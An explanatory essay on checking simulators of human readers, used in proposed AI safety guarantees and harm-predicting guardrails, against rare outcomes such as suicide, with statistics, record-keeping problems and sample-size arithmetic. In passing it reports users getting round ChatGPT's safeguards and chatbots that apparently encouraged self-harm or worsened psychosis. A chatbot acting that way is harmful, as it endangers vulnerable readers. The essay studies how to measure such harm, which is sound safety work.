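# Checking simulators of human readers against rare harmful responses to text

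## What is a reader simulator, and why check it on rare harms?

A reader simulator is a learned model that takes a text and a description of a reader and estimates the probabilities of that reader's possible responses. Given a chatbot's draft reply and a few facts about the person who will receive it, a simulator might return a 60 per cent chance that the person asks a follow-up question, a 5 per cent chance that they give up in annoyance, and a very small chance that they hurt themselves. Social scientists already use such models as cheap stand-ins for survey respondents. Some AI safety researchers want to use them for a more demanding task, bounding the probability that an AI system does harm. If the system affects the world mainly by writing to people, any such bound depends on predicting what people do after reading.

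The responses that matter most for this purpose are very rare. A rare harmful response is self-harm, violence or an attempt to build a weapon that would not have happened if the person had not read the text. A simulator can predict ordinary responses well and still be badly wrong about these, and any safety guarantee based on it would then be unreliable.

### The guaranteed-safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the idea of such a guarantee most fully. It argues that testing is not enough. Before releasing a model, developers have people or programs try to provoke bad behaviour, which is called red-teaming, and then fix the failures they find. This cannot show that no failures remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper calls for developers of high-stakes AI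 to provide quantitative assurances like those regulators expect for aircraft and nuclear plants.

Under their definition, a guaranteed-safe AI system has three parts besides the AI itself. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the AI against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces the guarantee. The guarantee is at best a formal proof, but it can also be an upper bound on the probability of violating the specification, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as the computation runs longer. A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy π (the rule by which the AI chooses its outputs) and a world model m. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.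 The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible.

This last requirement is hard to meet for a chatbot. A developer could check a specification about outputs alone, such as a list of forbidden phrases, without knowing anything about readers. But a rule against harming people concerns outcomes, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that verifying a claim about outcomes requires a world model. Their example is a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, so a robust version of the rule would need a very detailed model.

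*Human–AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food and is told to take a bowl. The instruction is harmless in itself, but it could lead to danger if the child picks a metal bowl and puts it in the microwave. A safe reply would have specified a microwave-safe bowl, and to give that reply, the chatbot has to predict what the child will do next.

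So the world model has to include people, as Dalrymple and colleagues accept. They doubt that anyone can write an accurate model of human users by hand, so it would have to be learned from data. But they warn that many learned models make confident but wrong predictions in novel situations. They also doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate. On their scale of world models from 0 (no model) to 5, a trained black-box simulator is at level 1. A system may combine levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of its users.

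In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) argues that a world model used as a guardrail must predict what users will think of a response and detect when the response puts someone in a dangerous state of mind. He is pessimistic about the science available for this. Physical theories have a clear domain of validity, explain a lot of data with few assumptions, and make predictions, but theories of social life mostly do none of these things. He thinks a modest theory can still give a broad spread of probabilities, though the guardrail would then block more than necessary.

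Some proponents of the framework do not want it used for this job. Nora Ammann, one of its co-authors, wrote in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the approach is not a promising route to safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally. She also thought it a poorer fit for problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless something like the law of large numbers averages them out. A commenter on her post asked how one would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, meaning a model that errs only towards caution.

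Other researchers have proposed guardrails that rely on predictions of harm. Because nobody can test every pair of query and output, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proposes declining any output whose probability of harm is too high. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) assigns the estimate to a "Scientist AI", a system that predicts whether another AI's action or answer will lead to harm and can block it. The newest version, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), compares the predicted odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it abstains, and withholds the answer when the first exceeds the second by more than a threshold. LawZero, the Montréal nonprofit behind the work, announced it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which describes the intended use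 as judging whether other AI systems' actions and responses may cause harm.

Bengio and colleagues prove in that 2026 argument, under stated assumptions, that training is unlikely to yield a predictor that causes harm through many coordinated errors. The proof does not cover harm from uncoordinated mistakes due to lack of data. Their safety claim is also relative to the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from the training data, which may differ from the true ones. A guardrail could underestimate how badly a fragile reader will take a reply because the data included few such readers, so someone still has to compare its predictions with what readers do.

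### What goes in and what comes out

A reader simulator takes in a text and a description of the reader. The text can be a single reply, an article or a whole conversation so far. The description can be a line of demographic facts or hours of interview, but it is never complete. Bajcsy and Fisac model the user as having beliefs and intentions that shift with each message and with events outside the conversation, and that the AI cannot observe directly. The simulator outputs a probability for each possible response within a stated period, such as the month after reading.

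Researchers build simulators in several ways:

- They fine-tune a language model on the results of psychology experiments, as Binz and colleagues did for Centaur with data from 160 experiments.
- They give a language model one real person's interview transcript or past survey answers and have it predict that person's answers, which makes it that person's "digital twin".
- They prompt a language model with a few characteristics, such as age, gender and education, and ask how a user of that sort would respond.

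These methods predict answers to ordinary surveys fairly well. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recommends them, for now, for pilot and exploratory studies. A simulator's mistake does little harm in a pilot study, because a later study with people can expose it. When a simulator is used as a guardrail, no study with people checks its prediction before the reader sees the text.

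### The quantity a guarantee needs

People harm themselves and others for reasons that have nothing to do with what they have just read. A simulator that returned only the probability of harm after a text would therefore make any text with vulnerable readers look dangerous. The useful quantity is a difference:

P(harm | text, reader) − P(harm | no text, reader)

The attributable risk of a text is the probability of the outcome after reading it minus the probability without reading it. Suppose a reader has a 10 in a million chance of self-harm over the next month without reading a certain reply, and a 13 in a million chance after reading it. The attributable risk of the reply is 3 in a million. Both probabilities describe the same reader under two conditions, only one of which happens. Comparing people who sought out the text with people who did not is different, because the two groups may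 have differed from the start.

Attributable risk is also a net figure. A reply that leads 5 readers in a million to harm and keeps 2 others from it has an attributable risk of 3 in a million, and the risk is negative if the reply keeps more readers from harm than it leads to it.

"No text" needs a definition too. The reader might get silence, a refusal, a search engine's results or another chatbot's answer, and the attributable risk depends on which. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the thesis of the British government-funded research programme she directs, gives an example specification that sets an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. Bengio and colleagues compare with abstention. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm in which an event must cause an outcome worse than some default, and an alternative would have led to a better one.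 They let the default depend on context. None of these baselines is neutral, because doing nothing may carry its own risk for a person in distress who has just asked for help.

The scale used to measure a change in risk also matters. Bengio and colleagues set their threshold on log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). For rare events, a difference in log-odds is close to the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. A rise from 10 to 13 in a million is therefore a change of about 0.26, and a rise from 10 to 13 in a thousand is a change of about 0.27, but the first adds 3 cases per million readers and the second adds 3,000. The ratio has the advantage that it stays correct if a simulator understates both probabilities tenfold, whereas the difference between the probabilities shrinks to a tenth of its true size.

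A risk of 3 in a million is nearly negligible for any one reader, but across a billion users it would mean about 3,000 people harmed. Ammann's exception for the law of large numbers applies here. Nobody could predict which users would be harmed, but if users acted independently, the total would typically vary by only fifty or sixty either way. So the total is predictable if somebody knows the risk is 3 in a million.

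The risk may also be spread unevenly. If 1 reader in 100 has an attributable risk of 300 in a million and everyone else has none, the average is again 3 in a million. A simulator of the typical reader would correctly estimate that reader's risk from the text as zero, but would miss the risk to the 1 in 100.

### Three questions for a check

A check of a simulator can test its absolute probabilities, its ranking of texts from less to more dangerous, or the direction it predicts for a text's effect. Suppose two replies have true attributable risks of 1 and 3 in a million. A simulator that estimates 100 and 300 in a million overstates both risks a hundredfold but gets the ranking and direction right. One that estimates 3 and 1 in a million gets the direction right and the sizes roughly right, but it reverses the ranking, which would lead a developer to send the worse reply.

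The information a developer needs from a simulator depends on the decision. To judge whether adding a crisis-line number to a reply helps or hurts, the developer needs only the direction of the effect. A system that picks the safest of several drafts needs the ranking, and if sending nothing is one of the candidates, a correct ranking also gives the direction of each draft's effect. A guarantee that puts a numerical bound on the probability of harm, as Dalrymple and colleagues describe, needs the absolute probability.

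The usual test of absolute probabilities is calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she forecast a 30 per cent chance. Rare harmful responses lie in the tail, the extreme, low-probability end of a distribution, and a simulator's good overall calibration is very weak evidence that it is accurate there. If 3 readers in a million respond harmfully to a text, a simulator that predicts "no harm" for everybody is right about 999,997 of them but misses all 3 harmful responses.

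Finer scores also miss errors on rare responses. Binz and colleagues scored Centaur by average log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gave more probability to what people actually did. If a simulator put the probability of a harmful response at 0.3 in a million when the true rate was 3 in a million, it would lose about four millionths of a point per response on that score, far too little to notice. Across a billion users, it would predict that 300 people respond this way instead of 3,000. Tail calibration, which is calibration on extreme outcomes only, therefore has to be tested separately.

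Most existing validation studies don't test whether a simulator gets the probabilities of rare responses right. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers justify replacing real people with simulated ones. Some check whether the simulator reproduces the direction and statistical significance of known effects. Others correlate simulated with real effect sizes across many experiments, which comes close to testing ranking, but a simulator can do well on this while exaggerating every effect. Others measure how accurately the simulator predicts individual answers, which bears on absolute probabilities, but for common responses.

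Hullman and colleagues argue that such partial agreement cannot rule out systematic bias, even under optimistic conditions. They favour collecting real responses from a smaller group of people and using them to correct the simulated ones. For rare harms, those real responses are missing. Hullman and colleagues also report a proposal to use simulators for studies that are hard or impossible to run with people, including ones that pose new ethical risks. The case for simulation is strongest for these studies, but they also make it hardest to check whether the simulator is right.

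Ordinary checks of a reader simulator against human data are difficult for self-harm, violence and weapon-building, for three reasons. These outcomes are so rare that even a very large study may contain no case that the text caused. They are also poorly recorded, so the count can be far from the true number. And it is unethical to show people a text to learn whether it drives them to harm.

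## How often do these harms happen, and how reliable are the records?

Suicide is the best recorded of the outcomes a reader simulator would have to predict. Records of violence that followed reading a text, or of attempts to build a weapon, are much sparser. Even for suicide, official figures show only how many people died. To check a simulator, researchers also need to know which of those people had read the text and whether they would have died without reading it.

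### Official rates

In the United States, 48,824 people died by suicide in 2024. *Mortality in the United States*, a National Center for Health Statistics report (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026), gives a provisional figure of 48,789 for 2025. *Suicide Deaths*, an analysis by the American health policy organisation KFF, puts the age-adjusted rate for 2024 at 13.7 per 100,000 people. For England, the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) counted 1,493 registered suicides in the last quarter of 2025, a provisional yearly rate of 11.4 per 100,000. A person picked at random in either country therefore has roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying by suicide in a given month, without accounting for what they read.

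This base rate varies a lot between readers. The US CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics* reports that the 2024 suicide rate was nearly four times as high among men as among women, and highest in people aged 80 and over. A simulator that gave every reader the national average rate would start with the wrong base rate for most of them.

Non-fatal outcomes are far more common than deaths, but the figures for them are much less certain. The CDC estimates on the same page that 14.3 million American adults seriously thought about suicide in 2024, 4.6 million made a plan and 2.2 million attempted it, or about 45 attempts for every death. The death count comes from death certificates, but the number of attempts comes from a national survey in which people report on themselves. Hospital figures on self-harm fall between the two, because they include only people who came for treatment and whose injuries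 the staff coded as deliberate.

### From the event to the record

If a person reads a chatbot's reply and hurts themselves that night, the event can help test a simulator only if somebody notices it, classifies it as self-harm, and finds out what the person had read. This process is called ascertainment, and it loses cases at every step.

Deaths rarely go unnoticed. By May 2026 the National Center for Health Statistics had processed 99.9 per cent of the death records for 2025. But a person injured at home may tell nobody, and many people at high risk have no clinician to tell. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* cites a finding that 4 in 10 American teenagers who had a major depressive episode in the past year received no mental health services. It also cites a 2023 CDC survey in which 9.5 per cent of high-school students reported a suicide attempt.

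Classifying a death as suicide takes time because it requires a judgement about what the person intended. The United States publishes final death statistics about 11 months after the end of the year, partly because some causes need investigation, and its provisional total of deaths for 2024 turned out slightly too low. Scotland reports "probable suicides", according to Mental Health Innovations, a British charity. England has two official series. *Near to real time suspected suicide surveillance (nRTSSS) for England* gives a rate of 9.8 per 100,000 for January 2026 and 9.7 for the month before, while the ONS rate for registered suicides in the last quarter of 2025 was 11.4. The two series cover different deaths, because a coroner's inquest can delay registration for months, so the gap is not simply an error in one of them. Still, if a text raised the suicide rate by a few per cent, the effect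 would be smaller than this gap.

The last step, learning what the person had read, probably loses the most cases. Death certificates have no space for it. Therapists could ask, but patients often don't mention it. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* surveyed people who had used chatbots for mental health support, and 64 per cent of those then in psychological treatment had not told their therapist. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, reports that some patients disclose the chatbot but not what they shared with it. The hospital knows the outcome but doesn't have the text, and the chatbot company that has it seldom learns what happened.

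Records can miss most cases because some are lost at each step. In a made-up example, a chatbot's replies lead 1,000 people to hurt themselves. If 300 of them see a clinician, the clinicians record 240 of the injuries as self-harm, and the notes mention the chatbot in one in five of those, then a search of the records finds 48 cases. A simulator that correctly predicted 1,000 would seem to overestimate the harm about twentyfold. Correcting the count would require the real fractions, which nobody has measured and which change as clinicians hear more about chatbots and start to ask about them.

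### Health records

Two research teams have searched psychiatric records for harm from chatbots. In Denmark, Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard of Aarhus University examined the records of nearly 54,000 patients treated by one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. Staff had written more than ten million notes in that time, according to Petrova (2026) in *AI and mental health*. The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and a list of misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of them read each note independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 patients. Delusions were the most common problem, with 11 patients, and 6 cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently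 constructive ways, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

Dividing 38 by 54,000 doesn't give a usable rate, because the staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots. Their notes mention chatbots for only about 0.2 per cent of patients, whereas the *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature, cites a survey in which around half of American adults used them. Even allowing for the different country and date, the Danish notes must have missed nearly all of the patients' chatbot use, harmful or not. Dividing by 126 doesn't work either, because that figure includes only patients whose chatbot use staff thought worth recording.

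Many cases may well go unrecorded. Østergaard told Aarhus University, for its article *New research*, that "we are only seeing the tip of the iceberg". But some of the 38 patients might have deteriorated without a chatbot, and people who are getting worse may turn to chatbots more. Østergaard also attributes part of the rise in such notes to growing awareness among staff, so the rise is not a reliable measure of how much harm has increased.

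In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (October 2026) examined records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, and 73 remained after they read the notes. Chatbot use appeared to have worsened the psychosis in 28 of these patients. For another 28, AI figured in a delusion but the notes recorded no chatbot use. The remaining 17 had used a chatbot harmlessly, for instance to look for recipes.

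Of the 28 patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to worsen, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 patients whose chatbot use was harmless. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people early in the illness may be especially vulnerable. Alternatively, clinicians may ask more questions and record more of the answers when they first assess someone's psychosis. The chart review cannot distinguish between these explanations.

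The headline rate, 0.013 per cent, is 28 divided by all 215,712 patients. Bergson and colleagues describe it as conditional on a diagnosis of psychosis, but most of those patients presumably had no such diagnosis, so the rate among patients with psychosis must be higher. The Danish rate for delusions alone is 0.02 per cent, or 11 patients in about 54,000. The two rates look similar, but both depend on what clinicians happened to write down. The American team did not look for suicide or self-harm after chatbot use, so the 6 Danish cases are the only ones from either search that directly concern those outcomes. Neither team knows how many patients used chatbots and came to no harm, so neither can calculate a rate of harm among chatbot users to compare with a simulator's prediction.

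### News reports and case collections

News coverage favors the most severe cases. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, found 71 news articles covering 36 cases, published between September 2025 and January 2026. Of the 61 articles whose outcome they could code, 35 described a death by suicide and 2 described a suicide attempt, whereas attempts outnumber deaths by about 45 to 1 in the general population. These figures count articles, so a death covered by several newspapers is counted several times.

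Lawsuits help explain the pattern because they give reporters named people and chat transcripts. Of the 45 articles for which the reviewers could code legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. More than half of the 61 articles relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, and only one relied on police or medical documents. Just 4 of the 71 articles explicitly acknowledged another explanation for what had happened. Chung and colleagues state that their percentages describe news coverage and do not measure the risk to users.

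Reports collected from users and people close to them contain a very different mix of harms from news coverage. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 such reports, about half of them first-hand. Delusions appeared in 102, suicidal thoughts in 11 and self-harm in 4. Part of the difference from the news is unavoidable, because people who have died cannot submit first-hand reports. These sources show that some users come to serious harm while using chatbots, and they are useful for working out what a simulator should be able to represent. They cannot be used to determine whether the simulator's probability should be 1 in a million or 100 in a million.

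### Why surveys and classifiers overcount

Clinical notes and news stories miss cases because they depend on somebody volunteering the information. A survey asks everyone in the sample, and an automated classifier can read every conversation. For rare outcomes, though, both tend to err in the other direction. The reason is simple arithmetic:

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

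Here p is the true rate, sensitivity is the share of real cases that the measure detects, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves out. If a survey question has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 96 per cent, 4 per cent of respondents will appear to report the behaviour even when p is zero. Doubling p from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 raises the observed rate only from 4.09 to 4.17 per cent.

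The second term of the formula creates a false-positive floor, a rate of false reports equal to about 1 minus the specificity, below which true rates cannot be seen. To detect an outcome that affects 3 readers in a million, a measure would need to give false reports for fewer than 3 in a million unaffected readers. That requires a specificity above 99.9997 per cent, far higher than any questionnaire achieves. Researchers can subtract the floor if they know its value precisely, but at these rates even a tiny error in that value is larger than the rate they want to measure.

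*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimates that around 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.05 per cent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking and 0.01 per cent contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warned that, because these events are so uncommon, even small differences in measurement can significantly change the numbers. It added in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases.

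OpenAI did not publish a sensitivity or specificity with these estimates, but the formula shows how much the implied true rate depends on them. If the system detects 90 per cent of real cases and has a specificity of 99.9 per cent, an observed rate of 0.15 per cent implies a true rate of about 0.06 per cent. If the specificity is 99.95 per cent, the true rate is about 0.11 per cent. The difference of 0.05 percentage points in specificity nearly doubles the estimated true rate, and measuring that difference would take a very large validation sample.

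The estimates also concern signs of distress in conversations, and do not show that ChatGPT caused the distress or that anyone acted on it. About 1 in 20 American adults seriously thinks about suicide each year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will receive messages from people who are having such thoughts.

Bergson and colleagues' figure of 0.013 per cent is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's figures for psychosis and mania are shares of users and of messages in a single week. Bergson and colleagues write that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's, but the similarity between 0.013 and 0.01 is a coincidence, because the figures measure different things.

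In a newer outside estimate, the share of ChatGPT conversations about mental health varies 23-fold depending on the definition. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, used a language model to classify 620,699 conversations from a public collection. The rate was 0.21 per cent when they counted only conversations in which a real, identifiable person explicitly sought help for a psychological problem, and 4.90 per cent when they counted any conversation that touched on mental health.

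They also checked the classifier against human reviewers on 370 conversations and found a sensitivity of 87 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. At that specificity, the classifier would flag 5 per cent of conversations even if none concerned mental health, which is more than the broad estimate of 4.90 per cent. The specificity was probably somewhat better across the whole collection than in the small sample, where it could easily be off by two points in either direction. The two human reviewers disagreed about 6 per cent of the sample, which is more than the rate the classifier was meant to estimate, so the standard for judging it was also uncertain. The narrow definition adds further requirements, so its false positive rate should be lower, but the check did not measure it separately.

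### The bleach survey

The clearest example of the floor comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In June 2020 the CDC reported an online survey in which about 4 per cent of American respondents said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to prevent infection. The figures for soapy water and household cleaner were the same. Applied to the whole country, that would be more than ten million people for each practice.

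Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, repeated the survey with the same questions and sample provider, but added some checks. They surveyed 600 people in June 2020 and 688 in July, and got 4 per cent again. The checks included word-matching questions to catch inattentive people, and questions with only one sensible answer. Almost 6 per cent of the first sample said they had suffered a fatal heart attack, and about 12 per cent claimed to know the meaning of "wuttlet", a made-up word.

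Between a quarter and a third of the respondents failed at least one check. In the first sample, 37.9 per cent of those who failed said they had drunk or gargled at least one of the products, compared with 1.3 per cent of those who passed. In the second sample, Litman and colleagues also asked people to confirm their answers. Twelve respondents who had passed the earlier checks reported drinking a cleaning product, but only 3 confirmed that they had meant to give that answer. Two of the 3 said they had swallowed it by accident. The third claimed to be 20 years old with four children and to weigh 1,900 pounds, and described the cleaning method with a string of random letters, leaving no credible report of deliberately drinking a cleaning product.

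Litman and colleagues conclude that drinking bleach against the virus was too rare for a national survey to detect, though they do not rule out that some Americans did it. They also found that careless answers distort estimates of rare behaviours most. Respondents who failed the checks were two to three times as likely as the others to report using household cleaner on their skin, which is fairly common, but eight to twenty-nine times as likely to report drinking or gargling bleach.

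False answers can also create false correlations, which matters more for reader simulators. People who say yes to one odd question tend to say yes to others. In the first sample, dangerous cleaning accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in reported health symptoms among respondents who failed the checks, but only 3.5 per cent among those who passed. In the same way, people who read a certain kind of text could appear to harm themselves more often because some respondents say yes to both questions. A simulator trained on those answers would learn the false link, and a validation study that used the same survey would appear to confirm it.

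### Chatbots that encourage self-harm, according to teenagers

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reviews a survey of 3,466 American adolescents by the criminologists Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, in which 14.7 per cent reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0 per cent that one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. It is unclear how many of these reports are real and how many belong to the background rate of false answers in surveys.

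Boys, 13-year-olds and heterosexual teenagers reported many of the harms more often, according to *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, Florida Atlantic University's account of the study. The researchers called the result for heterosexual teenagers counterintuitive, because earlier work had found greater online risk among LGBTQ+ youth. Joke answers could produce this pattern if younger boys give most of them. Teenagers have given such answers before. Litman and colleagues describe a large American study in which 253 adolescents said they had used an artificial limb for more than a year, but interviewers who met them in person could confirm only 2 of them.

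There are also reasons to take the answers at face value. Boys used chatbots more than girls did, and more often for friendship and emotional support, so they may have had more bad experiences. Other researchers have documented chatbots responding dangerously to simulated teenagers in distress. The 14.7 per cent figure is also well above the 4 per cent in the bleach survey. If the question caught every real case, the true figure would be about 11 per cent with a false-positive rate of 4 per cent, but near zero with a rate close to 15 per cent.

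It is also somewhat unclear whether the percentages are shares of all adolescents or only of chatbot users. Nagata and colleagues report them as shares of adolescents, but *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) describes the survey's overall figure, 47.1 per cent with at least one harmful experience, as a share of chatbot users. About 60 per cent of the sample had ever used a chatbot, so the choice of denominator considerably changes the estimated number of affected teenagers.

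Follow-up questions could settle much of this. Litman and colleagues recommend asking respondents to describe what happened in their own words and interviewing a few of them. A teenager who had really received such a message could probably say roughly what it was, or show it. Even an accurate figure would measure only what chatbots wrote, as teenagers remember and interpret it, and not how many teenagers then hurt themselves or the smaller number who did so because of the message.

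### Deaths that would have happened anyway

If a chatbot with 800 million users, about as many as ChatGPT had each week when OpenAI published its estimates, had no effect on suicide, around 110,000 of its users would still die by suicide every year at the American rate of 13.7 per 100,000, or about 91,000 at the English rate. That is about 250 to 300 deaths a day. The users live all over the world and differ in age from the general population, so either annual figure could be wrong by tens of thousands, but an error of that size would not change the argument.

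If these people opened the chatbot at least weekly, each of them would have a conversation on record from the last week of their life. Many would have written to it about despair, because people write about what is on their minds. In 20 of the articles that Chung and colleagues reviewed, the harm came within 48 hours of chatbot use. For people who use a chatbot every day, this timing does not by itself show a link, because any harm would fall within 48 hours of use whether or not the chatbot contributed to it.

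If the chatbot raised its users' suicide risk by 1 per cent, it would cause about 1,100 extra deaths a year, among 110,000 that look just like them. If it lowered the risk by 1 per cent, it would prevent about 1,100 deaths, and journalists could not report any of those. National statistics would not reveal either effect. According to KFF, American suicides fell by about 650 between 2022 and 2024, from 49,476 to 48,824, which it tentatively links to a new crisis line, wider benefits and distance from the pandemic. A 1 per cent effect on everyone in the country would be smaller than that drop, at under 500 deaths a year.

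The same arithmetic limits what we can learn from OpenAI's figure of 0.15 per cent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people showing signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. About 2,100 suicides would be expected among all users that week. Even if everyone who died had been flagged, more than 99.8 per cent of flagged users would not have died by suicide that week.

### What companies have to report

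*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tried to find out in how many conversations per year a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when American users sought support. It found no public source with complete data. Its search of incident reports produced two matches for 2024, both suicides, and twelve for 2025. Of those twelve, only six concerned individual people, while three were safety tests and three were composite stories. One of the composite stories was OpenAI's statement about the number of users with signs of suicidal thinking, perhaps a million a week, which counted as one incident, the same as a single death.

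The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* counts around 100 chatbot bills in American state legislatures in 2026, and governors signed 16 of them. Nagata and colleagues describe the resulting protection as uneven, with differing state laws and no federal oversight. Most of these laws cover how a chatbot should behave, such as pointing users in crisis to help, and they produce no data unless companies must also report.

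Two laws do require reports. One, the European Union's AI Act, has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025. These include events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health. To report a suicide, a company must first learn of it and then judge that its model played a part, so these reports will miss cases in the same ways hospital records do.

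Under California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, operators of companion chatbots must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. Companies can easily count referrals, but the number will rise if more users are in danger or if the software gets better at recognising them. The law does not require companies to find out what happened to those users afterwards.

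## How much data would it take to check a very small probability?

Even if researchers knew about every case of self-harm and what each person had read, a study of ordinary size would contain few cases or none. The number of readers needed depends on what the check has to establish. Showing that a risk is below a given level takes the fewest readers, and showing that a text raised the risk slightly takes far more.

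### The rule of three

Suppose n people read a text and none of them comes to harm in the following month. If each had the same probability p of harm, and their outcomes were independent, the probability of seeing no cases was (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is large, an empty result is very unlikely, so an empty result is evidence that p is small. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that would produce an empty result only 5 per cent of the time:

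(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n cases, we can be 95 per cent confident that its probability is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations without a death. A surgeon with 300 such operations can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the death rate is below 1 in 100. By the same rule, bounding a risk at 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 readers without a case, and bounding it at 3 in a million takes a million.

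The rule applies only when a study has no cases, and a large study of suicide will nearly always have some. At the base rate of roughly 1 death per 100,000 people a month, an average of 3 in 300,000 readers of a harmless text would die by suicide within a month, and the chance of no deaths is only 5 per cent. Among a million readers the average would be 10, and nobody could tell which of those deaths, if any, the text had caused. The rule is more useful for outcomes with a base rate close to zero, such as attempts to build a weapon.

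It also rests on three assumptions, and a check of a reader simulator would strain all of them.

- The cases must be independent. If harm tends to come in clusters of three, because one person's act prompts others, an empty study is weaker evidence and the bound rises to 9/n.
- The texts and readers in the study must be like those the simulator will meet later. Suppose 1 text in 1,000 is dangerous and a study covers 100 texts with 10,000 readers each. It has a million readers, but there is a 90 per cent chance that none of them saw a dangerous text.
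- Somebody must notice every event. If researchers learn of only 1 case in 20, the bound is 60/n, and a million readers without a recorded case show only that the risk is below 60 in a million.

Some statisticians object to relying on such upper bounds at all. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that a deliberately cautious bound can lead to bad decisions later, and that "it is better to be candid than conservative". Suppose a developer has tested an old reply on 100,000 readers and a new one on 1,000, with no harm in either group. The upper bounds are 3 in 100,000 and 3 in 1,000. A system that relied on these bounds would treat the new reply as a hundred times more dangerous, when the only known difference is that fewer people have read it.

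The paper's remedy is to start from a prior, a probability distribution that represents what is already known, and update it with the data. This is sensible when good evidence supports the prior. For a new reply, though, the most obvious source of a prior is a reader simulator, which is what the study was meant to check.

### Comparing readers with non-readers

A check on attributable risk has to compare two groups. In the ideal experiment, researchers would assign people at random to read the text or not. Let p₁ be the rate of harm without the text and p₂ the rate with it. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

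n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here z₁ is 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5 per cent when the text has no effect. z₂ is 0.84, which gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is real, known as 80 per cent power. The square of their sum is 7.85. The expression in square brackets measures how much the two rates vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many people.

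The American suicide rate is about 14 per 100,000 a year. If a text raised it by 20 per cent, to 16.8, the difference would be 0.000028 and the expression in brackets 0.000308. The formula then gives about 3.1 million people per group, followed for a year. About 430 people would die in the group without the text and 520 in the group with it. Chance alone typically shifts the difference between these counts by about 30, so the study would be just large enough to detect the 90 extra deaths reliably.

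| Rise in suicide risk | Extra deaths per million people a year | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 140 | 170,000 |
| 50 per cent | 70 | 560,000 |
| 20 per cent | 28 | 3.1 million |
| 5 per cent | 7 | 46 million |
| 1 per cent | 1.4 | 1.1 billion |

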